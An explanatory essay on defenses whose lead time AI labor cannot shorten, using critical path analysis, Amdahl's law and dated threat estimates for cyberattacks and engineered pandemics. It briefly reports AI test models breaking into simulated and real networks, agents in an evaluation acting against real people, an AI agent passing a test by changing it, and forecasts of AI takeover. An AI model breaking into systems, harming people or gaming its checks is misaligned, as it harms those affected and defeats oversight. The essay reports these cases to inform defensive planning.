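# Defenses That AI Labor Cannot Quickly Speed Up

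## What makes a defense fast or slow to build

Defenses against attacks differ widely in how long they take to put in place. When a software company fixes a flaw in a popular program, it can copy the corrected version to a million computers within a day, at almost no cost per additional copy. Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way from power station to city, take much longer. They can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build each one to order for a single site, so a utility has to order a spare years ahead. Both the software fix and the spare transformer can protect a city against an attacker who breaks into a grid operator's computers to cut off the power. AI systems can already do a good part of the work of finding the flaw and writing the fix, but so far they do little to shorten the wait for the transformer.

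A defense is any measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed, or less harmful when it does. In computer security, *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) defines "security" as preventing and detecting intrusions, and "resilience" as keeping systems running and recovering after an intrusion. Our definition deliberately covers both, so it includes the software fix, which is security, and the spare transformer, which is resilience.

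AI labor is cognitive work that AI systems do in place of people, such as coding, analysis, design and planning. The lead time of a defense runs from the decision to build it until it protects people, so it includes the time to deliver a respirator after it is made and to install a patch after a hospital has downloaded it. A slow step is one whose length depends on factories, construction, biology or approvals rather than on thinking. By this definition, a slow step can take less time than other steps. Concrete may need only a week to harden enough to build on, while a programming job may take a human team two years, but hardening is the slow step because extra AI labor would barely shorten it.

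Most defenses involve some work that AI labor can quickly speed up and some that it can't. If AI cuts the design of a vaccine from months to days, more AI labor on the design can save at most those remaining days. One general form of this observation is Amdahl's law in computing, in which the unchanged part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Another is the Baumol effect in economics, in which hard-to-automate work takes a growing share of cost as other work gets cheaper.

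### Four sources of slowness

Manufacturing is the most familiar cause of delay. In the spring of 2020 the world had enough mask designs but ran short of masks, largely because it ran short of melt-blown polypropylene, the fine plastic fabric that does the filtering. Few firms build the large, specialized machines that make this fabric, and a new machine took months to arrive.

A defense requires construction when it has to be in a particular place. A district that wants cleaner air in its schools has to send a contractor to each building to fit ducts and fans, often during the holidays, and finishing one school does little to speed up the next.

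Some defenses take time to build because they depend on biological processes. If volunteers in a vaccine trial receive two doses four weeks apart, giving the doses takes four weeks, no matter how capable the system that analyzes the results. The researchers then have to wait for immune responses to develop, and often for enough volunteers to be exposed to the disease.

Approvals and adoption are harder to classify, because they look like thinking. An AI system may read a regulatory filing in minutes, but someone with authority still has to sign it, and then other people have to change what they do. In October 2025, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior advisor at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described one such chain on the podcast of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. A junior employee persuades a manager, the manager persuades someone higher up, and a grant goes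 through two, three or sometimes four layers before it is approved. She said nobody would trust that process with a billion-dollar decision, and she did not know what would replace it.

Why a step is slow matters as much as where it falls. The gap between vaccine doses depends on how immune systems work, so more money can't remove it. Cotra's layers of approval exist because an organization chose them, and it could drop them next week. Transformers are a mixed case. Winding, drying and testing one takes a certain time, but a good part of a years-long quote can be time spent waiting behind other customers, and a second production line, paid for in advance, would shorten that wait. A rough test is whether a country at war would still face the delay. If it wouldn't, the delay comes from habit or budget. AI labor may not shorten such delays either, but money and political will can, so a planner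 who treats them as physical limits will give up too early.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every stage of developing a military technology, from battlefield observation through research, prototyping and testing to manufacturing. Once AI makes intelligence abundant, laboratories, manufacturing lines and test ranges will become the scarce inputs. This is a forecast about AI that the essay treats as still to come, but the mask shortage showed the same problem on a small scale, when the design was freely available but the machines to make masks were not.

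### The two threats

An engineered pandemic would start with a germ that someone has built or altered to spread more easily or kill more people than natural ones do. *The Challenge of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Connell, 2017) gives the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's definition of the wider class, which covers deliberate, accidental or emerging biological events that could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster". AI can give people knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center rank AI-assisted pathogen design as the pathway with the gravest long-term consequences. They add that an attacker still needs a laboratory, trained people, special equipment and a supplier of synthetic genetic material, but that these hurdles are getting lower.

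In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that attackers are limited relatively more by information and hands-on know-how, and defenders by manufacturing capacity and physical infrastructure. AI makes information easier to get, so it should speed up attackers more. They acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether AI gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons, but they want the United States to build defenses anyway, since these "will take time to build". The difference is one of degree, because attackers also have to do physical laboratory work. But it explains why people now worry about how long defenses take to build, as well as the quality of the science behind them. A piece in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that prevention alone will not be enough, so the outcome depends on how fast US defenses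 can respond and whether the infrastructure for a response already exists.

The other threat is cyberattacks on infrastructure, in which an attacker breaks into the computers behind power, water, hospitals or payments to stop the service or damage the equipment. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury jointly warned financial firms that frontier AI models already exceed a skilled human practitioner in cyber capabilities, and work faster, at larger scale and at lower cost. The three institutions asked the firms to improve their ability to recover as well as their handling of software flaws.

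AI labor helps both attackers and defenders. A tool that finds vulnerabilities can be used to patch them or to exploit them, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a general hazard of building AI for defense. The difference in speed comes from physical work. Luisa Rodriguez, in her summary of an interview on military AI, contrasts physical warfare, which is slowed by logistics, with cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. An attack on a power grid begins in software, where defenders can also use AI labor, but it may end with burnt-out equipment that a factory has to make again.

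Even software defenses take longer to build than the idea of a million AI copies at work implies. Fist and colleagues endorse "Operation Patchlight", a proposal they describe as a three-year national effort. It would use advanced AI to find and patch flaws in open-source code before attackers exploit them, and would give the defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing.

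### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying principle, differential technological development, in 2002. Under this principle, societies should hold back technologies that raise the risk of catastrophe and speed up those that lower it. He returned to it in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 paper in *Global Policy* that the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls important. The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, based on the danger they add or remove. It doesn't separately address defenses that have been designed but would take ten years to install.

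In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on catastrophic risk, argued that cheap genetic sequencing, physical barriers, sterilization and robotics point toward a world that can immediately contain any new pandemic. These measures work against any germ, give little help to weapon-makers, and can be ready before an outbreak. He also asked whether rich countries could live at a standard inspired by the highest-security biological laboratories, where staff wear pressurized suits and powerful filters keep germs from escaping. The cost would be high but not absurd, since such laboratories cost roughly $700 to $1,200 per square foot to build, and the median home in San Francisco sold for close to $1,000 per square foot.

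Shulman described his answer on timing as a guess. He thought that with years of warning, some rich countries could manage the conversion using existing technology, but only by mobilizing as they did in the Second World War and spending most of their economic output on it. He did not expect any nation to spend that much on speculation about a future risk. He claimed that the buildings would take years, but he thought the obstacles were mainly money and motive. He did not recommend starting on the slowest items first. If anything, his essay suggests that advanced AI would help, because it could make societies rich enough to afford the buildings and supply robots to speed up production in a disaster.

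*Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, which refers readers to Shulman's essay, points out that governments can stockpile protective equipment before anyone knows what the germ will be. They cannot do this, or can only partly do it, with vaccines and many drugs, because those have to match the germ. Equipment that takes a long time to manufacture can therefore still be ready on the first day of an outbreak, while some of the work on a matched vaccine can't start until the outbreak does.

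Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, popularized the principle under the name "defensive acceleration" in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". He wanted people to build faster and to favor technologies that help defenders over attackers. He divided defense into the world of atoms, which covers disease and physical infrastructure, and the world of bits, which covers computer security and misinformation. This division roughly matches the one between slow and fast defenses, but Buterin drew it to show the range of things worth building and did not rank them by lead time.

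In March 2025 Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published two papers that take AI labor into account. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Some preparation can therefore wait. For example, searching by hand for drug candidates has limited value if AI will soon search far better. Other preparation cannot wait, partly because of what the paper calls "time lags". Its examples are treaties and institutions that take years to negotiate, people who need training before they can make good decisions, and the years that politicians and chief executives stay in office. The examples do not include factories or building sites. In a separate passage on new weapons, the paper calls for far-UVC lamps (which use ultraviolet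 light to inactivate germs indoors), advanced protective equipment and pathogen tracking "as soon as possible", but it gives no lead time for any of them.

The same paper also supports an objection. It accepts that physical labor, laboratory equipment and experiments that must run in sequence, such as human drug trials, will slow progress, but it expects the delay to be manageable. AI researchers could design far better experiments, reanalyze old data and replace some experiments with simulation. Later, it expects robots to build robots and factories, with industrial output doubling every few years or even every few months. Readers who accept that forecast have less reason to hurry with slow defenses, provided the factories are built before the attack.

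Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which came out three days later, is about speeding up useful AI applications such as forecasting, negotiation aids and monitoring for pandemic germs. It argues that a gain of a few months can matter if a protective capability then arrives before the dangerous one it counters. It also advises leaving some work undone when AI will soon do it cheaply. The obstacles it lists that better AI would not remove include poor user interfaces, weak demand and missing complementary technology. These are obstacles to adoption, and the list does not include manufacturing or construction.

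In her interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra used "crunch time" for the period when AI automates AI research and society tries to use that same AI labor for biodefense, cyberdefense and other protective work, which could last a year or less. Wiblin summarized her view as being that, before then, people should concentrate on things that inherently have long lead times. But she also expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, and thinks such systems could be running physical machinery, including chip factories, within a year or two after that.

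This history led to the thesis that the slow defenses should start first. An hour of human analysis today may be nearly worthless if an AI system can do the same analysis for pennies in two years, whereas waiting two years to order a transformer delays its delivery by two years. A government that followed the thesis would order equipment and fill stockpiles before paying people for code or designs that AI may soon produce. The reasoning depends on the slow steps staying slow for as long as the danger lasts, and on the danger arriving before AI-run industry can produce physical defenses on short notice. It also does not show whether any particular slow defense is worth its price.

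## How to find the steps that AI labor cannot shorten

To start the slow parts of a defense early, a planner has to know which parts those are. They are often not the parts that take the most work. Project managers find them with critical path analysis, a scheduling method that engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s. With AI labor added, the procedure runs as follows:

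1. List every step that the lead time covers, with its length in calendar time.
2. Mark which steps cannot begin until another has finished.
3. Find the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Its length is the lead time.
4. Estimate how much AI labor could shorten each step.
5. Put in the new lengths and find the critical path again, because it may now run through different steps.

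In an invented example, a city wants a backup pump for its waterworks so that an attacker who takes over the main pumps can't cut off the water. Design takes 6 months, the regulator's approval 4, manufacture 12 and installation 2. If each step can start only when the one before it is finished, all four are on the critical path and the lead time is 24 months.

Now suppose AI labor makes the design ten times faster. Design falls from 6 months to 0.6, and the lead time falls from 24 months to 18.6. Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 conference paper by the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the general form:

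S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the overall speed-up, p is the share of elapsed time that AI shortens, and s is the factor by which AI shortens it. In the pump case, p is 6/24, or 0.25, and s is 10, so S is 1/(0.75 + 0.025), or 1.29. As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the lead time approaches 18 months. Doubling the speed of design saves 3 months, half of the most that faster design could save.

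AI will usually shorten several steps by different amounts. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives the overall speed-up in that case as S = 1/(w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + …), where each w is a step's share of the original time and each s is that step's speed-up. The table applies this formula to the pump.

| Change | Design | Approval | Manufacture | Installation | Lead time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
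| None | 6 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Design ten times faster | 0.6 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18.6 |
| Instant design | 0 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18 |
| Design ten times faster, approval twice as fast | 0.6 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16.6 |
| Manufacture twice as fast | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 18 |

Doubling the speed of the factory is worth as much as abolishing design altogether.

### When steps overlap

The formula holds only if each step starts after the previous one ends. Suppose the only new part of the pump is its controller, and the motor and casing are a standard model. The city could order the motor and casing on the first day, and its engineers could design the controller and get it approved while the factory builds them. Design and approval together take 10 months, so they finish 2 months before the factory does. With installation, the lead time is 14 months.

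In this schedule, a tenfold faster design saves no time. The approved controller would be ready 7.4 months before the motor instead of 2 months before, and the lead time would still be 14 months. Ordering the motor early saved ten months without any AI, which is more than instant design could save in the original schedule. The risk is that the regulator may insist on a different motor after the city has paid for this one.

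Speeding up a step can also shorten the lead time by less than the time saved on that step. If approval took 8 months, design and approval together would take 14, which is 2 months longer than the factory takes, and the lead time would be 16. Making design ten times faster would then cut 5.4 months from design but only 2 from the lead time, because after the first 2 months the factory would be the longest chain.

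*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in chip design. A tool that writes designs faster may save no time if its output was already waiting for review. Wang therefore recommends recording when each task starts and ends and what it depends on, because adding up the running times of separate tools gives the wrong answer.

### Estimating what AI can shorten

The fourth step is the least exact. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) splits a project's time into a part that technology can compress and a part that it can't, divides the first part by the expected speed-up, and adds the second back. In its example, a 36-month research project has 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth.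 If AI speeds up the mental work a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the project takes 12.2 months. If robots also speed up the other 9 laboratory months 25-fold, it takes 3.6 months. The 3 months of waiting then make up 83% of the project, up from 8%.

The hundredfold and 25-fold figures are assumptions drawn from strong results on particular tasks. The team surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers. Seven thought the figure for running experiments was too high, and all seven who answered about designing experiments thought that figure was too high as well. Results on single tasks can greatly overstate how much faster a whole project will go. One company that runs a remote-controlled laboratory claims to produce publishable data 90 times faster, in a day instead of three months, but by its own figures the time to publication only halved, from about two years to one.

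The estimate should include the time people spend checking the AI's work. Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that an AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without error in only about 37% of attempts if nobody corrects its mistakes along the way. The estimate should also describe what AI a particular regulator or factory will use. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that people may keep doing work that AI could do equally well at the same cost, because of slow adoption or regulation.

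Three errors are common enough to check for by name.

AI labor can shorten the time people spend working on a step without shortening the time the step spends waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review of a scientific paper took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each round. An AI reviewer that read the paper in a minute would save only about six hours of the 17 weeks if the paper still waited just as long in people's inboxes. Recording the step as six hours would miss nearly all of the delay, while recording it as 17 weeks of mental work would lead people to expect far too much from AI.

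**Ignoring queues.** Suppose a laboratory can test ten pump controllers a month, and AI labor lets engineers around the country submit thirty a month. After six months, 120 controllers are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait a year. So AI labor can lengthen the wait for a step even if the step itself takes no longer. Wang's rough condition for avoiding this is that the arrival rate times the average time per item, divided by the number of testers, must stay below one. Cheap screening can help by keeping weak designs out of the queue, but it can't replace the final test.

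**One mistake is to treat the time an approval takes as fixed.** Ethics approval for biomedical research takes 50 to 138 days on average, depending on the study. A range that wide suggests that much of the time depends on how institutions work. Four of the seven researchers who answered Hebenstreit's question on this thought a hundredfold speed-up was plausible. Regulators can also start earlier, as they did in 2020 when they reviewed Covid vaccine data while the trials were still running. The opposite mistake is to assume that the whole approval will disappear. A planner should separate the paperwork, the time in the queue and any period of observation, because AI labor may nearly eliminate the paperwork without shortening the observation at all.

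### Cost and time

The Baumol effect is about cost and Amdahl's law is about time, though people often mention them together. The economist William Baumol illustrated his effect in the 1960s with live music. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, while factory workers now produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

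Suppose the pump's design costs $4 million and its manufacture another $4 million. If AI cuts the cost of design to $40,000, manufacture rises from half of the total cost to 99%, although nothing at the factory has changed. If AI also raises pay in the rest of the economy, the factory may have to charge more for the same pump.

A planner needs the critical path to decide when to start, because a step's cost doesn't show how long it will take. The regulator's approval may cost almost nothing and still take four months, while the motor may be most of the bill and lie off the critical path. The planner also needs the Baumol effect to judge what the hard-to-automate parts will cost later. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones expects bottlenecks to be scarce and so to earn high returns. One of his examples is the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes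 for producing computer chips. If he is right, a government that waits until everyone wants the same slow item will probably pay more for it.

A small model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) shows how long this could last. In the model, computers take over all cognitive work after about 11 years but can't do the physical work until about year 92. In between, workers in physical jobs receive half of all income. That share comes from assuming that the two kinds of work count equally, and the dates come from very rough guesses about computing power, so the model illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast.

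### Weak links

Economists use a related idea to ask how much a whole economy gains when one kind of work becomes nearly free. The economist Michael Kremer based his 1993 version partly on the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write total output Y as a combination of the outputs of separate tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

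Y = (Y₁^r + Y₂^r + …)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, which makes r negative and every task essential. Even if all tasks but one had infinite output, total output could not exceed the output of that one.

If σ is one half, then r is −1, and the formula for two tasks becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task produces 1, the total is 0.5. Raising the first task's output to 10 raises the total to 0.91, and as that output grows without limit, the total approaches 1. This is the same algebra as Amdahl's law, with shares of output in place of shares of time.

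Jones applies the model to software, which is about 2% of US GDP. He calculates that unlimited software would make the economy "just 2% richer", because everything else people need would still be as scarce. Amdahl's law gives the same figure if p is 0.02 and s is infinite.

The result depends on σ being below one. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about AI research, where a shortage of computing power or data matters more if researchers can't replace it with something else. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also rest on that assumption, and in them growth speeds up only gradually until the last weak links are automated. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects much faster growth because automation may come sooner. For a single defense, a planner can often check directly how well one step can substitute for another. Extra design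 work can't pump water without a motor, but better design may let the city use a smaller motor, which makes the two steps partial substitutes.

Jones also argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. An economy has to automate nearly all of its weak links to get the large gains, whereas an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. He gives the example of a criminal using an AI system with superhuman coding skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the waterworks, the attacker has to take over one controller, while the city has to finish design, approval, manufacture and installation before it can use the backup pump.

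Liang reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In Liang's model, AI speeds up the use of existing knowledge, such as known cyberattacks and known biology, much more than it speeds up new discoveries. But attacks also have weak links, such as the laboratory needed to make germs, and a defender who removes one stops the attack. The imbalance that Jones describes is greatest when an attack consists entirely of software.

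### Redesigning around the slow step

The main reply to this argument is that Amdahl's law treats the list of steps as fixed, but AI labor can change the list. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) includes a fixed division between the two parts of a computation among the assumptions that no longer hold for modern computers. Programmers already take advantage of this. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025), a paper on chips that do certain calculations very fast, advises programmers to move as much of a problem as possible into those calculations, which raises p, the share of the time that benefits.

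In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task such as tilling the soil can likewise stay the same while people invent new procedures for it, from hand tools to an ox and plow to a satellite-guided tractor. A planner looking for a redesign should therefore ask what a slow step is for. The city needs a certain flow of water at a certain pressure, and a large custom-built motor is one way to get it.

Suppose AI engineers design a controller that runs several small pumps together, using a type of pump that suppliers keep in stock. The design is harder, so it takes 1 month even with AI. The regulator has never seen such a system and takes 6 months to approve it instead of 4. Assembly takes 3 months, and installation takes another 3 because there is more pipework. Done in sequence, these steps take 13 months, compared with 18.6 if AI only speeds up the old design. If the supplier assembles the pumps during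 design and approval, the lead time falls to 10 months, and approval becomes the longest step on the critical path.

AI labor can also enlarge a task instead of shortening it. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people with more processors tend to solve bigger problems in the same time, whereas Amdahl's law keeps the size of the problem fixed. Gustafson's law gives the gain as S = (1 − p) + p × s, where p is now the share of time spent on the accelerated part after the speed-up. If the city keeps its 24-month schedule and spends 6 of those months on design, with AI working ten times as fast as people, it gets 60 months' worth of design and 18 months of other work. That is 78 months of work in 24, or 3.25 times as much.

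The engineers could use the extra design work to run the controller through thousands of simulated attacks or adapt it for other towns, but the factory would still deliver one pump. So the extra work that Gustafson's law describes helps most where mental work itself provides protection, as when AI reviews ten times as much code for flaws. Attackers benefit in the same way when they do more routine mental work.

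### Testing whether a redesign is real

A redesign can appear to save any amount of time on paper, so the city needs a way to tell whether the saving is real. It should first write down the standard the defense has to meet, before the redesign begins, and not let the designers change it. Wang warns that an AI agent may pass a test by changing it, for example by lowering the speed that a chip has to reach. Similarly, a redesigned pump system might be ready in 10 months only because it delivers less water.

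A redesign also has to save more time than it adds. Wang gives an invented example in which a change to a chip takes 100 units of time, with 20 for writing it, 10 for coordination and 70 for checking. An AI tool that writes 20 times faster brings the total to 81. If engineers also reorganize the checking to reuse three quarters of their earlier results, which adds 4 units of record-keeping, the total falls to 32.5. But if the change affects the whole chip, they can reuse nothing, and the total is 85, higher than the 81 without reorganizing. For the pump, the added time includes the regulator's two extra months and the additional month of pipework.

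A trial run is better evidence than either calculation. The city could time one small pumping station project from the first drawing to the regulator's signature. Wang recommends counting attempts that never reach acceptance as failures instead of dropping them from the average, because a process that takes 10 months when it works but fails half the time has a lead time longer than 10 months.

For defenses, the redesign should also work when everyone wants it at once. Suppliers may stock enough small pumps for one city in an ordinary year but run out within days if an attack leads fifty cities to order from the same warehouse. A city that had not bought its pumps beforehand would again have to wait for them to be manufactured.

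## How to set the date by which a defense is needed

Planners need a date to count back from before they can use a lead time to decide when to start. This need date is the date by which a defense should be working, given when the threat may arrive. The latest start date is the need date minus the lead time. Suppose a city expects that attackers could take over its water pumps starting in January 2029, and a backup system takes three years to build. The latest start date is January 2026. If the city starts building in January 2027, it is already a year late, even though the attack isn't possible yet.

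Large quantum computers, which do not exist yet, could break much of the encryption that protects data today. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to replacements, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later, so replacements are needed before such a computer exists. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, the latest start date is the year the computer arrives minus the years the data must stay secret and the years the replacement takes. If a record must stay secret for ten years, the replacement takes four, and the computer arrives in 2035, the latest start date was 2021.

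The date to start can also change without an attack. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and the experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The NSA still told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move at once.

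### How close the cyber threat is

Some of the best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models on simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

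The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to design and build the Zero Energy cyber range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

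The test was easier for the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human team was defending the network, and a router error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The simulated company did commercial research and had no pumps or breakers, so the results are better evidence about break-ins to office networks than about damage to equipment.

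Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework, but that no model solved the 15 hardest challenges in one set of OpenAI's tests.

AI agents have also reached real systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which test models got into other organizations' platforms. AISI had a similar incident in which agents in one of its evaluations acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

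Companies can restrict who uses their best models, but that protection does not last. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, so if the current gap holds, an open model of similar ability would appear between about March and June 2027. The need date for defenses against break-ins to ordinary company networks has therefore either passed or is a few months away. This fits Haigh's advice that organizations fix flaws within hours, not days, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

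### How close the biological threat is

The date is harder to set for biology, because an attacker must do physical work as well as obtain information. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. High means roughly that a model could give novices meaningful help in making known threats. OpenAI gives the same rating to GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that it offers only to approved organizations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that this model passed the High mark in three of four evaluations once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI adds that such tests do not fully measure a model's ability to cause harm.

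SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and found mixed changes from earlier models but no "distinct step change" in biology (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, SecureBio expects biological danger to grow along a spectrum, without a single clear line. If so, planners will not get an announcement that the threat has arrived.

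AI can already design simple viruses that work. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used it to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Only about 5% of the designs were viable, and the viable ones closely resembled existing viruses. A researcher in AI bioengineering, writing in War on the Rocks, finds those limits reassuring, along with the amount of skilled manual work the project needed.

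The most direct evidence on novices comes from a randomized trial of 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025. After eight weeks, four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) had completed the core laboratory tasks, against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the comparison. It thinks the data make a large effect unlikely but cannot pin down a small one.

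Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, one of the trial's researchers recalls in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI. High test scores did not lead to laboratory success for beginners in the trial. SecureBio and the research institute RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Later models may make fewer such mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about a need date in 2028. The trial also did not test trained people. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude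 AI* (2026).

### Planning with a spread of dates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. According to the report, AI progress could plausibly stall, continue or speed up sharply before 2030.

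Newer estimates still have wide ranges. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a November report in which METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A capability that was 24 months away at the old pace would then be 12 months away, or anywhere from 8 to 18. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, while many others remain skeptical of such short forecasts. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister that progress could speed up greatly in 2027, but said they did not know when or by how much.

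A planner can use the disagreement by giving each possible date a probability. The table shows an example for an invented threat and a defense with a three-year lead time.

| Threat arrives in January of | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 10% | January 2025 |
| 2029 | 15% | 25% | January 2026 |
| 2030 | 25% | 50% | January 2027 |
| 2031 | 20% | 70% | January 2028 |
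| 2032 or later, or never | 30% | | January 2029 or later |

A planner who wanted one date would probably pick 2030 and start in January 2027. The defense would then have a 25% chance of being late, because the threat may arrive in 2028 or 2029. Cutting that chance to 10% would require a working defense by January 2029, and the latest start date for that has passed. The planner could still meet that deadline by shortening the lead time to two years, perhaps with the kind of redesign that replaced one large pump with several small ones.

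### What a year of delay costs

A defense that arrives late still has value. If a country starts the defense in the table in January 2027, the defense works from January 2030. Starting a year later delays that to January 2031, leaving the country without the defense in 2030. The expected harm from the delay is therefore the chance of an attack in 2030 times the harm that the defense would have averted.

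Suppose that once the threat has arrived, the chance of an attack is 4% a year. The table gives a 50% chance that it has arrived by 2030, so the chance of an attack in that year is 2%. If an attack would do $50 billion of harm and the defense would prevent 40% of it, or $20 billion, the year's delay costs 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million.

If the defense costs $1 billion, waiting a year also saves $40 million in interest at 4%, and AI labor might take another $60 million off the design. The combined saving of $100 million is a quarter of the cost of delay. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack in 2030 were below 0.5%, which is $100 million divided by $20 billion.

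The cost of a delay depends on the risk in the year it leaves uncovered. A planner who instead used the risk in 2027, when the delay happens, would wrongly conclude that waiting is free, because the table gives no chance of an attack that year. The second year of delay costs more than the first. It adds $560 million because it leaves 2031 uncovered, when the chance that the threat has arrived is 70%.

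The calculation assumes that starting a year later means finishing a year later. The delay will be longer if other countries order in the meantime and the queue grows, and shorter if factories speed up. Waiting might also show that the threat is not coming. A one-in-ten chance of learning that in time to save the whole $1 billion would be worth $100 million, but waiting would still be too expensive in this example. Doing the same calculation for several defenses helps to decide which to start first.

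### Whether AI raises biological risk before lowering it

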